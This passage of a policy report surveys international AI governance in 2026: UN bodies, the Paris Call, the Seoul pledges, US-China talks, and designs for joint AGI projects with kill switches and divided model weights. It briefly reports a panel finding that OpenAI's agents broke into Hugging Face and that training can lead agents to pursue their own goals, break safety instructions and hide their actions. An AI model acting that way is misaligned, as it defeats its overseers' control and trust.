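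The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, add that the Panel found that about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

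In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, about two months after it happened. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) blames neglect of basic cybersecurity, but expresses more concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The Panel did not need UN approval for its findings, and it worked quickly compared with the UN's climate panel, which takes years over each assessment. Governments without their own AI laboratories could read an expert account of the incident that did not come from OpenAI.

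The Panel's authority depends on its independence, which some people doubt. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed the companies it assesses. The founding resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest but doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Publishing them would be an easy way to let outsiders judge the Panel's independence.

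The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. The meeting produced a summary of where views were converging but no decisions. Participants had submitted more than 1,500 written contributions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum that gives every country a voice will therefore spend much of its time on the computing power and skills that most countries lack, and less on limits for the few companies at the frontier.

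The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its co-chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. It currently has no mandate to meet after that.

### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. In September he had said that isolated, unverifiable pauses by individual companies would not solve the problem.

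Guterres has set a deadline without a draft text. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will inherit the plan and its deadline.

The US government opposes the UN's AI Panel. In February 2026 the American delegation forced a recorded vote on the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach" and objected to the UN regulating technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders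 call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The objection has some force, because American companies would bear much of the cost of a global limit, while most of the governments voting for it would have no frontier developer to restrain. But it applies much more to a future regulator than to the Panel, which cannot recommend policy. The US government also does not object to international coordination as such. In June, 34 other countries signed its joint statement on AI opportunity, which favours growth.

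Smaller states complain that they have too little influence over a technology that will affect them. In the February debate, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, asked for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants there proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would give countries access to computing power but no say in what the frontier laboratories build.

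### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person or by video. Their declaration, published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), stayed open to new signatures, so the lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The next day the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and left out one company, Sakana AI. Of the three copies, only the Canadian one does not include verification among the urgent tasks.

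The most concrete promise is that developers will install ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Many licensing proposals neglect those stages. The promise doesn't cover released weights, which developers no longer control, and some signers, such as Mistral, release theirs. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

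Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussion. On incidents, the signers only recognised the value of better reporting and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadlines.

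### What became of the Seoul pledge

The Paris Call builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish, by the next summit, in February 2025, a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level.

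In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies by March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge may have prompted up to nine more. The eight signers that had not published one faced no penalty. In September 2025, California turned part of the pledge into law by requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a framework. The pledge had made this easier because legislators could require something companies were already doing.

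The Seoul pledge's promise to stop has been much weaker than its promise to publish, because each company sets its own limit and can raise it when a model comes close. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web reported in November. The pledge made companies publish more, but there is little sign that it made any of them build less. For the same reason, the Paris Call's promises on disclosure will probably have more effect than its promises about safety standards.

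Governments can also lose interest in their own schemes. In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima process, under which companies voluntarily report on how they manage risks. Ministers updated the reporting rules in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the process in the texts G7 leaders issued a month later.

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any of these declarations, but the two have written down very little of what they have agreed. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without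 giving details. In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find this in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, nobody can tell what "involved" means. Even an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision. A narrower commitment does exist in writing. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

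The incident channel is the more promising result because both governments would benefit from it even if they agreed on nothing else. It still needs the common definition that Bengio and Altman asked for, or each side may report only what it finds convenient.

### Plans for Manchester and Shanghai

Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into a wider agreement. Both belong to the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails to keep humans in control (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The proposals include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human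 Control of AI at Center*, 2026). On 29 November the heads of the AI Security Institute had warned him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, just after Guterres's deadline expires. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact or reduce it to generalities. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise concludes that Britain needs the support of both countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing an AI law of its own. Britain could pass such a law without other governments' consent, so waiting gives them influence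 over British rules.

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which appeals to governments that put capacity-building first. That description does not suggest that it would restrain frontier developers. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the Security Council in September, while the United States rejected international controls. China gives up relatively little by taking this position, since its developers trail the American ones and a common limit would bind the leaders first.

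### How the ozone agreement hardened

Weak agreements sometimes become strong ones, and the best-known case is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention, a treaty adopted in March 1985, committed members only to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase the gases out completely and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Members can vote by supermajority to tighten the cuts on gases already covered, and the decision binds even those who voted against it.

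Governments did not wait for certainty. When they signed in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. This is encouraging for AI, where the Panel warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on. Other conditions are less encouraging:

| | Ozone, 1987 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government of the leading producer | The United States pressed for deep cuts | The United States rejects international controls |
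| What a rule would limit | Tonnes of listed gases | Governments have agreed no measure |
| What producers could sell instead | Substitute chemicals | Less capable models, which earn less |
| Reward for cheating | Sales of a cheap gas | Possibly a decisive military or economic lead |
| Pressure on outsiders | Members restricted trade with them | The United States and a few allies control chip exports |

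The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets members exempt national security. Treaty negotiations are also slow compared with AI progress. Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol, which is fast for diplomacy. At the current rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability would fall nearly ninetyfold in that time, so any compute threshold in the first draft would be out of date before governments signed it.

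The reward for cheating is the hardest of these conditions to change, because it comes from the technology. The American position could change much sooner. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and by 1986 its chemical companies feared further national rules that their foreign competitors would escape. Their main trade group then endorsed international limits. If Congress passed one of the current bills on frontier models, American AI companies would have the same reason to want their Chinese competitors bound by a treaty. National law on ozone helped to produce the international agreement that followed, whereas Britain has chosen to seek international agreement on AI before passing national law.

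## A joint international project to build advanced AI

Most of the agreements that governments have discussed so far would restrain AI companies from outside. In a joint project, governments would own some of the most advanced AI themselves and decide together what to build, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. The proposals for AI differ most in how they would treat laboratories outside the project. A "CERN for AI" would pool money and computing while private companies kept competing. MAGIC, a consortium proposed in 2023, would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI. "Intelsat for AGI", a plan from January 2026, would put an American-led coalition in charge and offer other countries a share of the profits if they did not compete to build AGI themselves.

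### A CERN for AI

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. None of them could match American or Soviet science alone, and many of their best scientists were leaving. According to Chatham House, each member sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists. Each country has one vote, no matter how much it pays, and a simple majority decides.

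Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) designed a European counterpart in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They estimate it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It would study how to make general-purpose models more reliable and easier to understand, build large models itself, and license some of them to trusted companies. The first full members would be EU countries and close research partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members, with access to less sensitive work but no vote.

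A board of government representatives would appoint the executive director and approve the largest decisions, such as whether to scale up a model or release it. Each country's voting weight could depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Two further boards of independent experts would advise the governments. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the work still served its purpose and publish some of its findings, while the Scaling and Deployment Board would check how well the institution followed its safety rules. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep ministers out of daily management, fearing that countries with a say over research budgets would favour their own industries.

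CERN was founded by treaty, and they think a new treaty would take too long to negotiate. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up under its existing treaties to do research with companies and partner countries. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking behind Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But EU auditors reported in 2024 that it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, partly because the specialists it needed were hard to find.

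Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute much of CERN's success to its treaty. The treaty provides stable public money for decades and keeps the laboratory independent of companies, single governments and the European Commission. A Joint Undertaking would take company money and have closer ties to the Commission. Speed probably matters more than these advantages of a treaty, since an AI laboratory that opened in the mid-2030s might be too late to influence anything. The Joint Undertaking's members could still commit money for several years at the start, as CERN's members do for at least seven.

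Even with secure funding, the laboratory would be small compared with its competitors. It would spend about €11 billion a year, whereas Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues answer that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively modest resources, had just shown what better methods could do. DeepSeek's example is less reassuring if training compute explains most of the differences between frontier models, as Mertens and colleagues found. The laboratory could still do valuable work on reliability. But Europeans would control only their own models, which would probably be somewhat behind the best, and they would gain no say over the American and Chinese ones.

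Others use the same name for quite different institutions. The Commission's planned gigafactories, a series of large supercomputers, are officially described as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens dismiss this description as playing with words. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has called for a CERN for AGI that would coordinate safety research between countries, and for an inspectorate like the IAEA.

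*My recent lecture at Berkeley* sets out the most ambitious version. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants a growing group of companies and countries to merge their frontier work in stages. They would first build chips and data centres secure enough that nobody could remove a model's weights without many people noticing. Next they would pool their safety research, with companies testing one another's models for dangerous behaviour, and agree on conditions for going further. They would combine their computing power and trade secrets only after those steps, to build AI well beyond human ability, and would then distribute versions of it around the world.

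The order matters because a merged project would produce stronger models than any of its members could alone, and thieves would take whatever it had not secured. A large lead would also give it time to stop and test. Brundage wants many people to share decisions about this concentrated technology, with governments and the public helping to set the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. Some decisions might go to people chosen by lot, because a country with a secret project of its own could use its votes to slow the joint one. He has no firm answer on military uses, and says he may stop using the CERN name.

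Because the label "CERN for AI" is vague, people who support one may have different projects in mind. A minister may think she is buying computers for universities, while a researcher expects OpenAI and Google to merge their best work. European governments could build the laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues describe with money and powers they already have, but it would not slow anyone else down. Brundage's version might end much of the racing, but rival companies would have to hand over what makes them valuable.

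### MAGIC, a legal monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that member states, rather than the companies, bring about the merger by prohibiting every training run above a set size except those at one international institution. The reasoning resembles that of the American consultants in 1946. If a model can become dangerous during training, inspecting the finished product is too late, so a trusted body should do the dangerous work itself.

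States would order cloud companies to block large training runs, check each other's enforcement and refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would remain legal. The consortium would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build stronger models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop until somebody made a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be scientific results, which it could share with all members at almost no cost.

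Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations in October 2023. If algorithms have become six times more efficient each year since, a run of that size could now match one that would have needed nearly 300 times as much compute in 2023. They expected this problem and proposed lowering the limit over time. They also point out that the consortium's own discoveries could add to the danger if they leaked. For example, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much stronger. Even researchers from member states would therefore see only vetted results.

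The plan therefore depends on secrecy. Scientists would work in a neutral country such as Singapore, where each would see only part of the project and could go to prison for leaking it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as an encouraging precedent because it hid the nature of its work while employing about 130,000 people. But spies revealed that work to the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

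The consortium would be open to all countries, though only a selected group of researchers would do the most sensitive work. Open membership would give small states influence that they lack today, but Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rules. *Taking control* (2023), which makes MAGIC part of a wider plan with a global cap on compute, leaves world leaders and AI experts to determine when further development is safe. Neither proposal includes a rule for what happens if the United States thinks a model is ready and China does not. This is the most serious gap in the design because the consortium would have a monopoly on advanced AI.

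Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to such a monopoly. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries might first ban large training runs at home and then turn those bans into a treaty.

### How Intelsat shared control

Governments have jointly built an important commercial technology before, under detailed rules about who decided what. In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T announced plans for a global satellite system. The Kennedy administration feared that AT&T would serve mainly the rich countries, where the telephone traffic was, and leave the developing world to Soviet influence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the alternative the administration chose. A 1962 law created Comsat, a private company with some government-appointed directors, to work with other countries. Two years later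 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded the organisation that became Intelsat.

The United States could have built the system alone, but imposing it on other countries would not have given it the propaganda victory it wanted. It kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, where developing countries were likely to demand one vote each, and gave members votes according to how much they were expected to use the system. Long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico counted towards American use.

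Forethought, a research organisation, puts the original American share of the votes at 60.1 percent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 percent, but the first figure is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists the American share as 61.0 percent, and the nineteen founding shares add up to 100 only with that number. Members who joined later could receive up to 17 percent of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. A share of 61.0 percent could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 percent, which would keep the United States in the majority however many countries joined, while a share of 60.1 percent could fall to 49.9.

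With that majority, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5, so the United States also needed some European support. On certain urgent matters, the required margin fell to 8.5 if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Those three countries then had exactly enough votes for the United States to win even if all the European members opposed it. Once newcomers had taken their full 17 percent, the three would have held only about 7.1 points, and the United States would have needed votes from at least one newcomer as well to outvote Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

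Comsat cast the American votes and managed the system. The allies accepted this because the agreement was temporary and bound the United States to negotiate a permanent one. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position later. The target date for permanent rules was January 1970. The rules took effect three years late, in 1973, and capped the American vote at 40 percent. Comsat lost its role as manager by 1979.

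Intelsat built a global satellite network quickly. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, helped by the American monopoly on launchers. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat had to charge all customers the same prices, poorer countries paid less too. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support the system, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

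### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill applies these rules to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The central idea, given in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that allies could get most of the benefit of joint control by influencing a small number of decisions, while the United States makes the rest. Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop the work further, and MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong.

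The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The plan follows the 1964 agreement closely:

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61 percent, falling to no less than 50.6 | 52 percent |
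| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some deadlocks | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who builds the technology | Contractors chosen by Comsat | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Permanent rules | Planned for 1970 | Within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner |

The contractor might be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would receive enough money for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than it could otherwise afford, and would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks a decisive lead justifies this because the project could then slow down at the most dangerous moments.

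Members could still train their own models, but for training runs above 10²⁷ operations they would need the project's approval and would have to let it check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. That limit already looks too high. According to Kaplan's figures, some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 used less than a tenth of it, so a company could build a competitor to the project without its approval. The project could change the limit, and would have to do so often.

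Countries that stayed out but accepted the limit would count as "in good standing". They would receive cheap access to some models, a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty, and a combined tenth of the project's equity. Half of that equity would be shared equally among the countries and half by population. Suppose 180 countries with 7.5 billion people qualified, including Kenya with 55 million, and the project made $1 trillion a year. Kenya would receive about 0.064 percent, or $640 million, which is roughly $12 per person. A seat on the board requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so Kenya would share in the benefits but have almost no control.

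### Who could block a decision

The United States would have 52 points, the other eight founders 15 between them, and countries in good standing 10. Other members could buy the remaining 23. Its majority would let the United States pass any ordinary measure alone and block any measure it opposed.

Major decisions require 66.7 points. They include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model or releasing its weights, changing the treaty, and limiting the AI's goals so that it is not loyal to any one country or person. The United States and the other founders together have 67 points, so they could pass a major decision even if all other countries, with 33, voted against it. But if one founder with an average share of about 1.9 points voted no, the remaining founders would have 65.1 and need support from other countries.

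Allies get most of their power from the second test, which counts founders equally. At least six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so any four can block it. Canada, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Germany could together stop the release of a model, even though four average founders would hold only 7.5 points in total. The United States needs at least five partners to get a major decision approved.

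The calculation changes if companies buy shares, because they would receive profits but no votes. If shares without votes drop out of the total, the United States becomes stronger:

| Who buys the 23 points | Votes in total | American share | Share of all nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of them | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 75.7% |
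| Companies buy all of them | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |

Once companies held 22 points, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. It would also have two-thirds before anyone had bought the 23 points, if unsold shares carried no votes either. But if the rule meant two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, company purchases would make it easier to block decisions. Once companies held all 23 points, only 77 points could be cast, and opponents with a little over 10 could block a decision.

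The founders' test would limit the damage under either reading, but the draft treaty attached to the plan omits it and requires only a two-thirds vote share. The United States might therefore be able to rewrite the treaty alone once companies had invested enough. The omission looks like an oversight, and adding one sentence to the treaty would fix it.

More importantly, the list of major decisions covers deploying a model but omits starting a larger training run and using an unreleased model to build its successor. An intelligence explosion would happen inside the laboratory, through those two choices. Members would have to agree by supermajority on a policy for scaling up safely, and the allies' influence over the most dangerous period would depend on how strictly that policy limited the project. Adding both choices to the list would be safer.

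### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rights would mean little if the United States could take the finished AI and ignore its partners. Half the project's data centres would be on American soil, and the American government could send soldiers into them. MacAskill therefore proposes two safeguards. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

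A standard mathematical method could enforce the second rule. Two points determine a straight line, and six points determine a curve whose equation goes up to the fifth power. An engineer can set the key to the weights as the height of such a curve where x is zero, and give each of the nine founders a different point on the curve. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and read the key, but five learn nothing about it, because their points fit every possible key equally well.

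The two safeguards would support each other. If American forces occupied a data centre, allied leaders could switch off its computers. American engineers might eventually remove the switches, but they would need parts of the key from five other countries to load the model again. The consultants of 1946 had no such safeguards for atomic plants. The best protection they could offer was to leave other countries equally well supplied.

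The protection is weakest while the model is running, because the chips must then use the unlocked weights. Someone inside the building might copy them before anyone abroad noticed. Protected areas inside chips can keep data secret even from the machine's owner, but Brundage notes that frontier models are too large for existing versions. MacAskill supports dividing the weights only if it is technically feasible, which would probably require better chips.

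MacAskill doesn't specify how many founders must act together to use a kill switch. If one is enough, any founder can threaten to shut down the project, and so can anyone who steals one government's codes. If six must agree, the United States could keep its computers running as long as three other founders sided with it. Requiring two or three founders would be a reasonable compromise. The divided key creates a similar problem, because four founders could lock the project out of its own model by withholding their parts.

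### Bureaucracy and concentrated power

MacAskill mainly worries that the project could make slow or incompetent decisions and concentrate too much power. If nine governments had to agree on everything, it might fall behind its rivals or fail to react when a model started to misbehave. Intelsat avoided this problem by leaving daily work to Comsat, and MacAskill's plan would similarly leave it to a contractor.

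The contractor would know far more than the governments supervising it. Its engineers would run the tests and explain the results to a board of diplomats. Chatham House similarly worries that a CERN for AI might depend on commercial laboratories for information and gradually come under their influence. The board would need its own technical staff with full access to the models, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose for their European laboratory. They also warn that public bodies often scrutinise small expenses while nobody can explain why a large programme exists.

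Whether a joint project concentrates power depends on what would happen without it. If the US government would otherwise build AGI in a project of its own, adding eight governments creates checks on its power. But if several regulated companies would otherwise compete, the joint project replaces them with one body, and its voting rules have to provide the checks that competition would have provided. MacAskill tentatively prefers the joint project in both cases, though his argument is much stronger in the first. Bostrom, a critic of joint projects, would rather let investors around the world buy shares in AI companies.

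A promise of permanent rules later would also protect the allies less than it protected the Europeans in 1964. The Europeans could wait because their own satellite technology was catching up. With AGI, the American position might become much stronger during the interim period, and five years after AGI the allies might have nothing left to bargain with. They should therefore settle the most important protections at the start, including the kill switches and the list of major decisions.

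### Where China fits

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept it, but he would encourage China to join later. To make that easier, he also leaves out Taiwan, which manufactures most of the chips the project would need. Taiwan could apply for ordinary membership, but it would not have a founder's vote, a kill switch or any part of the key.

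As an ordinary member, China could buy equity and receive profits. It could not block anything by itself, even if it bought all 23 points, while its main rival would have 52 points and half the data centres. A Chinese leader who believed that superintelligence would settle the balance of power would have little reason to accept. The penalty for refusing, exclusion from AI trade with members, would put little pressure on a country with a large home market and its own AI industry.

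A coalition that trained much larger models without China could also look like an attempt to win the race. Rendall and colleagues already think American policy might provoke China into racing. MacAskill would offer assurances about sovereignty, but China would have to trust promises from the side with the superintelligence. A share in the kill switches would be more convincing because China could use it if the coalition broke its promises, but the United States would be very reluctant to grant it.

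A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. MacAskill considers it less feasible, and expects it to concede more to authoritarian governments and to be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The same trade-off applies to MAGIC. Its monopoly would be safe only if every country with many advanced chips took part, but each additional government would make its secrets harder to keep.

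### Why governments might join

Other countries have an obvious reason to want a joint project, since they will have almost no influence over AGI if the United States builds it alone. The American motive is less clear, because the United States already leads in AI and its government rejects international controls on the technology.

One reason for a joint project is to share the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing received their tenth of the equity free and everyone else paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would contribute about $580 billion, the other founders $170 billion and later buyers $260 billion. But American companies can also raise very large sums from private investors without giving foreign governments a vote. A joint project might also attract researchers who would refuse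 to work for the American government alone, though nobody knows how many there are.

The allies' best argument is their role in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently replace, and other founding members of the project supply other essential parts. The allies could promise to supply the project first, or threaten to withhold supplies if the United States went ahead alone. MacAskill admits that such threats are far from politically realistic today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was close.

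He suggests that the allies form a coalition before approaching Washington. European governments did this with satellites in 1963 and got better terms than each could have got alone, even though they had no technology the Americans needed. The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea now have technology the Americans do need. This advantage is temporary, because it disappears if the United States develops its own suppliers or acquires enough chips to build AGI before the negotiations end.

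## Control through widely held shares

Treaties and joint projects require governments to agree first. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) instead proposes leaving development to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Each company's home government would regulate it but promise not to take it over.

In a preface to a later version, Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo approximates. He doesn't hold the view with great conviction. He spells it out so that people can compare it with a Manhattan Project for AI or a new international organisation.

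### An example company

Bostrom describes an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, listed on a stock exchange. Its owners would include individuals, charities and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. It would issue three classes of share, all with a claim on profits. In his illustration, a Class A share would carry one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. The company might reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to agree. Its founders might hold Class C.

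Suppose AGI Corp issues a billion shares with equal claims on profits: 900 million in Class A, 99 million in Class B and 1 million in Class C. Class A holders would receive 90 percent of the profits and cast 31 percent of the votes. Class C holders would receive 0.1 percent of the profits and cast 35 percent of the votes.

Foreign governments and their citizens, even those of rival powers, could invest too, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. If China bought its full 20 percent in Class A shares, it would have about 7 percent of the votes. The voting classes therefore affect foreign control more than the cap does.

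AGI Corp would put as many of its data centres abroad as security allowed. If the United States seized the company, other governments could seize the data centres on their own soil. This would make a seizure less rewarding but wouldn't prevent it, because the US government would probably still have most of the staff and a copy of the weights.

The American government could still ban an unsafe product, or halt development until the company met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. But if a regulator blocked the company's best model for a year, the share price might halve, and foreign owners could call that expropriation and demand compensation. A government that expected such claims might hesitate to use its safety powers. The promise would need an explicit exception for safety rules, but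 a government could use that exception as a pretext for breaking the promise.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. Governments could help a single company win with subsidies, restrictions on its rivals' chips and permission to buy competitors. Having won, it could refuse to build a harmful product without losing the business to a rival. But a single company would also create the concentration of power that MacAskill and Hadshar fear, and the public's protection would depend heavily on who held the votes.

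### Three reasons

The first reason is that property law already exists and has a long record, so Bostrom thinks it may hold up better under pressure than rules invented specially for AGI. However, that record comes from ordinary companies, none of which could have disarmed its own government. Foreign owners would be the least secure. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a Chinese official considering a large stake in AGI Corp would weigh the risk that China's shares could be frozen too.

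His second reason is that wide ownership gives many powerful people a stake in the company's independence. An American senator whose savings include AGI Corp shares would lose money if the government seized the company. Rival countries would get some of the profits and some votes, which might make them less hostile. Bostrom hopes this would make China's own AI programme somewhat smaller or less urgent, but he doesn't expect it to end the programme, because the United States might still refuse to sell China the strongest models. A rival might drop out of the race completely if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

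MacAskill designed his joint project for Forethought partly to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Shareholders can sue a government that breaks its promises, but a would-be dictator could ignore the court. The kill switches and divided keys in MacAskill's design would be more useful then, if they worked.

The third reason is feasibility. Anthropic published its plan to sell shares on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November. Governments could not conclude a treaty that quickly. But selling shares is the easy part of the model. Giving outsiders some control, for example through binding promises to foreign owners and votes for citizens of cooperating countries, still requires the consent of governments and founders who could lose power.

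### The inequality comparison

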